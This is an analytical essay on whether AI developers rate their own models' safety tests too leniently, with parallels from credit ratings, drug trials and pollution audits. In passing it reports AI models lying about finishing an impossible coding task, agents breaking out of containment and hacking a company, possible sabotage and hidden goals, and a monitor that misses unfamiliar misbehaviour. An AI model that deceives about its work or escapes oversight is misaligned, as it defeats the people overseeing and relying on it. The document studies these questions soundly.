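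A model that seems dangerous can also be good publicity, because it seems powerful. This could tempt a developer to exaggerate its abilities, but the developer gets most of the benefit without crossing a threshold that restricts sales. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" and, in the same sentence, placed them below its highest risk level. Both claims suited the company, though they may also be accurate.

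Nobody has measured how these incentives balance. The rewards of release are immediate and fairly certain, while lawsuits and lost trust are distant and may never come, so a developer is more likely to be lenient than strict when a result is close. Rating agencies have a similar problem, because years can pass before a default shows that a grade was too generous.

Strict consequences add to the pressure for leniency, because a rule that stops development when a model crosses a threshold gives the developer a strong reason not to find that the model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. This should reduce the pressure on its testers, but it also means that an unfavourable result now commits the company to less.

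### How far safety frameworks bind these choices

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table shows some of the criteria most relevant to a developer's discretion.

| Commitment | Highest score | Other companies |
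|---|---|---|
| Testing at set intervals | 100% (Anthropic) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Matching the elicitation that a real attacker could manage | 90% (OpenAI) | Five scored 0% |
| Letting third parties replicate the evaluations | 50% (Anthropic) | OpenAI was next, with 25% |
| Having third parties vet or help design the tests | 25% | None scored higher |
| Not interfering with third parties' findings | 0% | All scored 0% |

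A score of 50% means that a framework covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps. Even the two best scores for replication were given for something the company may choose not to do. The scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so companies may do more or less in practice than they promise. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since the 2025 versions scored here.

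Those revisions have mostly loosened the rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. In one example, Google DeepMind removed the reference to a doubling of speed from its threshold for AI-driven research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without that number, it is harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

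Where developers published an account of their revisions, it did not give the substance of 64% of the changes, and it did not mention 30% even in general terms. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. These figures need some caution because Claude models did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Other Claude models that coded a sample found similar overall rates.

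California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives safety frameworks some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was then reportedly nearing $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine equaled less than half an hour of sales. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it, which left the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

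## What outsiders found when they checked developers' safety evaluations

A developer can be lenient without breaking its own safety framework, so reading the framework does not show whether the developer was lenient. Someone outside the company has to compare the developer's results with a reference measure. In the few cases where this has happened, the outsiders usually agreed with the developer's overall verdict, but they also found weak reasoning, a miscounted survey answer and a set of safeguards that experts could bypass in six hours.

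### Public scores that disagree

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. The results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of these, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second party's result to compare it with.

Most of the lone results, which make up 98.2% of cases, come from outsiders such as the organisers of public leaderboards, not from developers grading themselves. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for AI agent benchmarks and in 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But these benchmarks are mostly public tests that anyone can run. Developers also base their verdicts on private tests, such as those behind Anthropic's CB-2 decisions, and the 0.8% figure is weak evidence of how often outsiders check those.

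Organisations that scored the same model on the same test in the same way often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points on a test marked out of 100. They flagged 94 of the 181 groups of comparable scores (52%). The share was only 7.2% among all combinations of model and test with more than one reporter, probably because many of those reporters used measures that could not be compared.

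The published gaps do not show who reported the higher score, because the formula subtracts the lowest score from the highest. Some of the gaps do not involve the model's developer. For Meta's Llama 3.2, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on a test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

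A few of the 94 gaps may also compare two different tests, because Reuel and colleagues' software matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time in a sample they checked by hand. Real gaps can have innocent causes too. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the public database behind these figures, reports that an older Meta model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on one benchmark with one set of test software and 48.8 with another. Scoring rules can matter even more, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

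The database records whether each result came from the developer or from someone else, so a researcher could calculate the direction:

signed gap = developer's score − outsider's score

Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported. If developers were no more generous than outsiders, they would have the higher score in about 90. Assuming the cases were independent and there were no ties, that number would fall outside 77 to 103 by chance only about one time in 20. A count of 120 would therefore be good evidence that developers were more generous.

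Developers know best how to get good performance from their own models, so a higher score from the developer than from outside evaluators would not prove leniency. On a test of dangerous capability, leniency would instead appear as a lower score from the developer, since a low score favours release.

The cause of any one gap would be hard to trace, because the database rarely includes the settings needed to repeat a test. For those 180 combinations, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

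### Topics that developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared how much developers and outsiders report. They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A report scored 0 on a topic for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

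Developers' average score was 0.77, and third parties' was 2.64. The method probably accounts for part of the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so those studies were bound to cover the topic in some detail. A developer's report that ignored the topic was still counted, with a score of zero.

Comparing developers' reports with their own earlier ones is more revealing. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although their earlier reports had shown they could provide this information. Meta gave detailed results on bias for Llama 2 but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another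 said of bias, "it's something we downplay".

These scores measure how detailed the reporting is, so they cannot show whether developers graded their models generously on the topics they covered. They do suggest that developers' selective reporting extends to leaving out whole topics. With only ten interviews, it is hard to say how often developers left topics out to avoid embarrassment, and several interviewees also mentioned a lack of good tests.

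### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR checked Anthropic's arguments about two risks from Claude Opus 4.6 claim by claim. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the risk that the model might itself act harmfully, for example by secretly weakening safety research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the risk that the model could automate scientific research, including research on AI. Anthropic had concluded in both cases that the risk of a catastrophe was very low.

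| | Sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that METR assessed | 15 | 5 |
| METR agreed | 10 | 4 |
| METR mostly agreed | 4 | 0 |
| METR was uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| METR disagreed | 0 | 0 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 7 | 3 |

METR reviewed each report twice, and the table uses the later reviews, which allow for corrections that Anthropic had made or planned. METR recommends relying on the earlier reviews, which assess what Anthropic originally wrote.

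METR agreed with both of Anthropic's main conclusions but found significant problems in the reasoning for half of the 20 claims. On sabotage, it was not convinced that Anthropic's tests would catch Opus 4.6 hiding bad goals, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. On automated research, it doubted that ruling out full automation was enough, because progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

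The automated-research review is the more critical of the two. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a major field of research. METR also said it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

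#### The missing survey answer

Anthropic's main evidence on automated research was a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The other five chose answers implying a higher risk.

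Anthropic then contacted those five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. The number of people who put the chance below 50% was therefore 11 before the follow-up and 15 after it, while Anthropic's summary implied 16. METR objected to the summary and expected Anthropic to correct it.

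One miscounted answer would not have changed the verdict, but the choice of whom to contact could have mattered more. Anthropic contacted only the five people with worrying answers, so only they had a chance to change them. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by contacting all 16. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

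The answers would have been weak evidence even without the follow-up. People would have ticked "unlikely" whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, and a 45% chance is far from reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

A developer can also explain away a bad score without changing it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's score for avoiding hateful content is 86.8%, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI left the lower score in the table. But high scores can contain marking errors too, and a developer has less reason to look for them.

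#### An error in the other direction

METR's review of the sabotage report also turned up a mistake that had made Anthropic's model look more dangerous. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it later told METR privately that the experiments had some flaws and the model's true ability was probably lower.

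METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. That is sensible because mistakes in both directions are as much evidence of imperfect work as of self-interest. To show that a developer had been lenient, a reviewer would need to find many errors, most of them favouring release.

### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

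When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it relied on safeguards to stop most customers from using the model for serious cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards before the release. It found a general way around them in six hours of expert work, and the method worked for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute, the government body that had defeated the earlier safeguards, could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI had also organised tests by other outside experts, and it says that the final version blocked every serious bypass those experts had found and verified.

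Blocking known attacks is weaker evidence than withstanding new ones, because a developer can fix the weakness a tester found and leave a similar one open. The most informative test would have been to give the institute's experts the final version and see how long they took to find a new bypass. If they had still found one in six hours, the changes would have achieved little, while several weeks of failed attempts would have been reassuring.

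In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Transformer complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. It accepts that they may have been, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious users. Its main objection is that OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model and had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

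On OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 avoided prohibited content 97.9% of the time when the subject was violent wrongdoing and 99.3% of the time when it was non-violent wrongdoing. The institute's finding does not show that OpenAI scored these tests leniently. The scores may still be accurate, since handling a fixed set of conversations is much easier than resisting a skilled attacker who keeps adapting. Readers can use OpenAI's figures to judge how the model treats typical difficult requests, but they need a result like the institute's to judge how well it resists determined criminals.

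OpenAI also deserves some credit, since it gave the institute access and published the embarrassing result itself.

### Rivals testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety. This reversed the usual incentive, because a company benefits when its rival's model looks bad.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic checked OpenAI's models for problems such as flattering users, trying to avoid being shut down and helping people do harm. It was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But it judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, meaning at least as reliable in behaving as its makers intended. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that o3 did better than Claude Opus 4, one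 of Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

Anthropic chose the tests and could have emphasised ones that favoured Claude. It instead published a result that favoured a competitor, which is good evidence that a developer's staff do not always find what suits their employer. However, each company knew the other was about to publish an assessment of its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

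The exchange did not measure score inflation, because Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's models instead of repeating OpenAI's. If o3 does well on one company's tests and badly on the other's, the tests may measure different things. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", meaning that the tester has wide discretion. Isolating leniency would have required each company to rerun or regrade the other's published tests.

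Such exchanges are also unlikely to become routine. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic as expecting such closely coordinated efforts to be only "a small part" of its safety testing.

### Bad news that developers published themselves

Developers have repeatedly published results that made their models look bad. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave false information on 33% of questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than its predecessor when coding for OpenAI's staff, although nearly all the misbehaviour was minor.

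The GPT-5.5 card also includes an unflattering result from Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory. When Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

In the same card, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in how it monitors its coding agents. An AI monitor rates their misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To estimate how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed most or all of the description of the relevant kind from the monitor's instructions. About 95% of the cases originally rated 3 would still have received at least a 2, but fewer than half would have received a 3, so staff could have missed most of them. OpenAI says it is developing extra checks for lower-rated cases. Few outsiders could have discovered the problem if OpenAI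 had not disclosed it.

These examples are evidence against the idea that developers hide everything unfavourable. They are weaker evidence about close decisions, where leniency would matter most, because none of the results kept a model off the market. A company can admit that a model invents facts and still sell it, and the admission makes its other claims more believable. An unfavourable finding that delayed a release or lost the company a large contract would be more convincing.

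Some disclosures also favour the company that makes them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that AI models had gone beyond the permitted limits of a hacking test. OpenAI published an account that attributed two of the 19 incidents to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to another company's models.

The number of unfavourable results a developer publishes does not show how many it has withheld. If one developer publishes eight of its 10 unfavourable results and another publishes eight of its 40, they look equally open from outside, although the first has withheld two and the second 32.

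### Which evaluations get checked

These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often developers are lenient.

Developers have a large say in what outsiders can examine. METR could review Anthropic's argument about automated research only because Anthropic provided private material. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part. Companies that welcome scrutiny may well be more careful than others.

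Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

Outsiders' choices can also make developers' safety evaluations look less reliable than they are. Outsiders have limited time, so they tend to examine the most prominent models and the claims they find least convincing. They also look for failures, and a safeguard that experts defeat in six hours attracts more attention than one they can't defeat.

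Suppose developers have carried out 100 safety evaluations, 20 of which are lenient, and every outside check reaches the right answer.

| How someone chooses the cases | Sound evaluations checked | Lenient evaluations checked | Share found to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers volunteer, mostly when they are confident | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Outsiders look for suspicious cases | 8 | 12 | 60% |
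| Someone draws 25 at random | 20 | 5 | 20% |

The first two methods produce estimates of 11% and 60%, although the true figure is 20% and nobody made a mistake. A random draw gives the right answer on average, but a single draw of 25 could easily contain two lenient evaluations or eight. The real cases were collected by a mix of the first two methods in unknown proportions, so they could make developers look better or worse than they are. Collecting more cases the same way would not solve this. A random draw would, but it requires a complete list of the evaluations developers have run, including unpublished ones.

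## How much to discount a developer's own result

The outside checks of AI developers are too few and too unrepresentative to show how lenient developers are on average. The size of the effect in schools, credit ratings or drug trials does not carry over to AI, so a reader can't use a figure from those fields to mark down a developer's result. The direction carries over fairly well, because graders with a stake in the outcome tended to give better results than the reference measure in all three fields.

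### Why the three figures do not average

A-level results rose by about half a grade when teachers replaced examiners. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category when borrowers began to pay for them, and industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report a favourable result. Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because the first two are differences on separate scales and the third is a ratio of proportions.

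Converting the three comparisons to a common unit would not solve the problem, because they measure different things. The half grade partly reflects the difference between forecasting an exam result and sitting the exam. The S&P figure measures the effect of borrowers' fees and excludes any leniency that already existed. The risk ratio partly reflects which drugs the companies chose to test.

A ratio can also give impossible answers in a new setting. If 90 of 100 neutral tests favour release, multiplying by 1.27 gives 114 out of 100. Inflation can vary widely around the average, too. S&P's analysts were far more generous to the weakest CDOs than to the strongest, so an average discount would have been far too small for the weakest.

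### Whether AI developers should be more lenient or less

The three fields are more useful as a guide to the conditions in which leniency grows.

| | UK teachers, 2020 and 2021 | Rating agencies | Drug companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Wide | Wide for complex products | Wide in design and publication, narrow in scoring | Wide at almost every step |
| Stakes for the grader | Mostly indirect | Fees from the borrower | Sales of the drug | Sales of the model |
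| Does the truth come out later? | No, nobody sat the exams | Yes, if the borrower defaults | Sometimes, through later trials and side effects | Sometimes, through incidents |
| Can others rerun the test? | Partly, by re-marking saved work | Yes, by rating the same bond | Yes, but slowly and at great cost | Cheaply, if the developer gives access |
| Penalties for error | Few | Large settlements, years later | Lawsuits and withdrawn drugs | Small fines, possible lawsuits |

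AI developers have the most discretion, which suggests stronger leniency. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software around a model changes its safety scores. Two common set-ups lowered Claude Opus's score by only 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, but another, which loses part of the material, lowered its score on a truthfulness test by 24.7 points. Automatic scoring limits this discretion, and the study used a fixed rule to score 80.7% of answers. But drug companies got favourable results even with blinded scoring, so automatic scoring probably reduces leniency without removing it.

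Developers may also be more lenient than rating agencies because a single verdict can hold up a developer's main product, while a rating agency risks one client among many. However, the staff who run safety tests don't sell the model, and many of them took the job because they worry about dangerous AI. The incentive to be lenient should also be weaker where the developer can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards and still release the model.

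Whether a false safety claim is later exposed depends on the danger it concerns. Millions of people use a popular model within weeks, so a false claim that it refuses ordinary harmful requests will not last long. But very few people will try to build a biological weapon with it, so a false claim that it cannot help them could stand for years. Drug companies have exploited such delays. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

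The law does not fill this gap. Under California's SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident must involve death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and the reports are exempt from public records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, want California to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. The public did learn about this hack, however, so bad news can get out without legally required reports.

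Leniency should be weaker in AI testing than in medicine, because a laboratory can rerun a test on an exact copy of a model but can't repeat a treatment on a patient under identical conditions. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the prospect of a second opinion improves behaviour. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering the same companies. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that the companies' managers also volunteered more bad news. But AI developers keep many of their most important tests private and decide who may test a version without safeguards, so the advantage of easy reruns is mostly theoretical for those tests.

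Developers face weak penalties for error. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption probably covers most cases where a developer unconsciously gives its own model the benefit of the doubt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Larger fines might not change much, since S&P's large settlement had no detectable effect on its leniency, though weak penalties would seem to make AI developers more lenient than rating agencies.

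Leniency is probably greatest when a developer runs a private test for a rare danger and the result decides whether it can sell the model. It should be much lower on a public test that anyone can repeat.

### What a pass is worth

Leniency matters because it changes how much risk remains after a model passes a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 models take a test and one in five is unsafe.

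| | Neutral test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 800 | 760 (95%) | 792 (99%) |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 200 | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| All passes | 780 | 872 |
| Chance that a passing model is unsafe | 20/780 = 2.6% | 80/872 = 9.2% |

The lenient test produces only 1.12 times as many passes, but a model that passes is 3.6 times as likely to be unsafe, because 60 of the 92 extra passes go to unsafe models. A modest-looking inflation figure, such as the risk ratio for drug trials, can therefore hide a large loss of information.

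The difference could reverse a decision. Suppose a company gains $1 million by using a safe model and loses $20 million by using an unsafe one. On average, the company gains about $460,000 by using a model that passes the neutral test, but loses about $930,000 by using one that passes the lenient test. A pass on the lenient test still lowers the estimated risk that the model is unsafe, which was 20% before any test.

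Changing one input of the neutral test at a time shows which of them matters.

| Change | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| 99% of safe models pass, instead of 95% | 2.5% |
| 40% of unsafe models pass, instead of 10% | 9.5% |
| Two models in five are unsafe, instead of one | 6.6% |

Score inflation makes a pass weaker evidence of safety almost entirely because more unsafe models pass. Passing more safe models makes a pass very slightly more reassuring. The share of all models that are unsafe also matters a great deal, and a reader has to estimate it from other evidence, such as how earlier models of similar ability turned out.

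In this example, the company should stop relying on a pass once the test passes about 20% of unsafe models. It only needs to know whether the test's rate is likely to be above or below that level, not the exact rate.

### Leniency that varies between developers

A reader can correct for leniency that is known and constant. Suppose three developers test how often their models refuse harmful requests, and the average leniency is 8 points.

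| | True score | Reported, if everyone adds 8 | Reported, if leniency varies | Varying scores, minus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 88 | 81 | 73 |
| Developer B | 75 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Developer C | 70 | 78 | 85 | 77 |

Subtracting 8 points from every developer's self-reported score corrects all the scores only if each developer inflated its own by 8. If the inflation varies but averages 8 points, the subtraction corrects the average but can leave the ranking reversed, so a customer who picks the model with the highest adjusted safety score could get the least safe one.

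Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, describe a mathematical model of this problem by Fischer and Verrecchia. A manager adds a bias to a company's reported earnings, and investors decide how far to believe the report. In simplified form, with safety scores in place of earnings:

weight on the report = V / (V + N + L)

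Here *V* is the variance in true scores between models, *N* is the variance from ordinary measurement error, and *L* is the variance in leniency that the reader cannot predict. Average leniency does not appear because the reader subtracts it.

If *V* is 100, *N* is 25 and leniency is fully predictable, the weight is 0.8. If *L* is 100, the weight falls to 0.44. Suppose models typically score 70 and a developer reports 90. Subtracting average leniency of 8 leaves the result 12 points above the typical score. Applying the weights to those 12 points gives 9.6 in the first case and 5.3 in the second, so the estimated scores are about 80 and 75.

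Ferri and colleagues studied a 2006 US rule that made companies disclose more about how they paid their executives, which let investors see more clearly what managers stood to gain from high earnings. Share prices responded about 20% more strongly to earnings surprises at companies that had to comply first than at those that had to comply later, although the effect appeared only at profitable companies. Ferri and colleagues also cite a study that found a 57% rise in the share price response around the time US regulators began inspecting auditors. AI developers could similarly disclose whether the people who decide on a model's safety have bonuses or shares whose value depends on its release.

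Leniency probably varies between AI developers, since it varies even between rating agencies with the same payment system. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared two issuer-paid agencies with the investor-paid Egan-Jones and found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were laxer. Applying the same discount to all issuer-paid ratings would therefore have marked down S&P's for leniency found only in Fitch's.

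A flat discount also gives developers less reason to be careful. If half of developers use the neutral test and half the lenient one, and nobody can tell which, 6.1% of passing models are unsafe. Customers will trust the careful developers less than they deserve and the lenient ones more. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* finds a similar effect in credit markets, where inflating some ratings left investors less well informed even when they knew about it and tried to correct for it. Some companies borrowed from banks instead of issuing bonds.

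Knowing how lenient the evaluator was doesn't fully make up for a pass reported without scores, either. A reader who knows that 40% of unsafe models pass can calculate the 9.2% risk but cannot bring it back down to 2.6%. With the underlying scores, the reader could apply a stricter pass mark.

### Why a reported failure counts for more

A grader who wants to pass every model will fail only the clearest cases, so failing the lenient test is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than failing the neutral one. The lenient test fails 8 safe models and 120 unsafe ones, so a model that fails it has a 94% chance of being unsafe. The neutral test fails 40 safe models and 180 unsafe ones, so the chance is 82%.

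Political scientists have made the same point about advisers. Building on Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985), Myers argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a minister who always favours intervention advises against it, the plan is probably very bad.

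This reasoning fails if the grader also gains from bad news. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model's hacking abilities were so dangerous that it was launching a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking benchmarks. In the invented example, if a developer also failed 10% of safe models to make them look powerful, the chance that a failed model was unsafe would drop from 94% to 60%.

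An outside check supported Anthropic's alarm about Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. A developer's bad news deserves the most weight when it costs the developer sales, as it did when Anthropic restricted access to the model.

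### Reading a system card

The reader should first identify the claim that matters for the decision, then ask which result would have contradicted it. STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, includes this question. McCaslin and colleagues developed the checklist with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of its questions also apply to tests for other dangers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports. The table combines some of STREAM's questions with the signs of leniency from the other fields.

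| What to look for | Raises the discount | Lowers the discount |
|---|---|---|
| The result that would have changed the verdict | The card gives none | The developer published a number before testing |
| The version tested | Only a version with safeguards | Versions with and without safeguards, exactly identified |
| Elicitation | No description, or scores still rising | Several methods, with the highest score reported |
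| Scoring | An AI judge that nobody checked | A fixed rule or human checks, with public code |
| Human comparison | "Expert level", with no account of the experts | Who the people were, how they were recruited and how they scored |
| Time and dissent | Release straight after testing | The time allowed for interpretation, and any disagreements |
| Missing tests | A test vanishes from one card to the next | The developer accounts for every planned test |
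| Outside checks | The outsider relied on the developer's account | The outsider reran the decisive test |

A change to a test is not suspicious if the developer explains it. OpenAI, for example, replaced the multiple-choice questions in a laboratory benchmark with open-ended ones for its o3 model, and said this made the test harder and more realistic.

*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends stating who carried out an outside check and what it covered. The reader also needs to know how much the assessor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an audited result needs some discount. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes.

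Missing information is harder to judge. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that if assessors fill gaps with their best guess, a developer with bad results does better by not reporting them. If assessors assume the worst, their ratings lose credibility, as happened when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little. A reader who only has to make a decision can avoid some of this difficulty by not relying on a claim until the developer fills the gap, without concluding that the model is dangerous. Some gaps are legitimate because the details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body and print its statement in the card.

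A card deserves no credit for being long. STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation. But developers should not benefit from publishing a short card that gives critics less to attack. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's include.

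Finally, the reader should make an optimistic and a pessimistic guess at the share of unsafe models that would have passed this test, and work out the remaining risk for each. In the earlier example, the company could act on the pass if both guesses were well below 20%, and should not if both were above it. If one is below 20% and the other above, more study of the card is unlikely to settle the question, and the company needs someone else to repeat the test. *Biased advice* also supports getting a second opinion. It reports that disclosing a conflict of interest often hurt laypeople's decisions when the advice was not biased, and that access to an unbiased adviser made the most difference.

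## Outside evaluators: who chooses them, pays them and can hold back their findings

A second opinion helps only if the person giving it is free to disagree. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily have needed a yearly report from an outside auditor since 1996, and many of these reports used to be false. In an experiment there, researchers measured the problem, then changed the auditors' incentives to see whether their reports would become more accurate.

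### Auditors hired by the factories

The High Court of Gujarat created the audits because inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Under the system described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

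The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories and auditors both said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements and analysing them in a laboratory. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

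Researchers tested the auditors' accuracy with repeat measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. Half of them, picked at random, came under a reform with four parts.

| Part of the reform | How it worked | Why it should encourage honesty |
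|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A draw decided which auditor each factory had to use | The factory could not rehire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| Fixed pay | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit | The fee did not depend on pleasing the factory, and auditors had a better-paid job to lose |
| Back-checks | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | A false reading could come to light |
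| Accuracy bonus, in year two | Auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks | Accuracy earned money |

These parts should reinforce each other. An auditor has a financial reason to be honest if:

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from a false report

If an evaluator has a 20% chance of getting caught cheating, the loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain to deter it. Random assignment and fixed pay reduce the gain, back-checks raise the chance of getting caught, and the bonus gives the evaluator more to lose.

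The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if an auditor reported them truthfully.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully on those under the reform, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Even an evaluator with a good reputation may behave differently when the terms of the work change.

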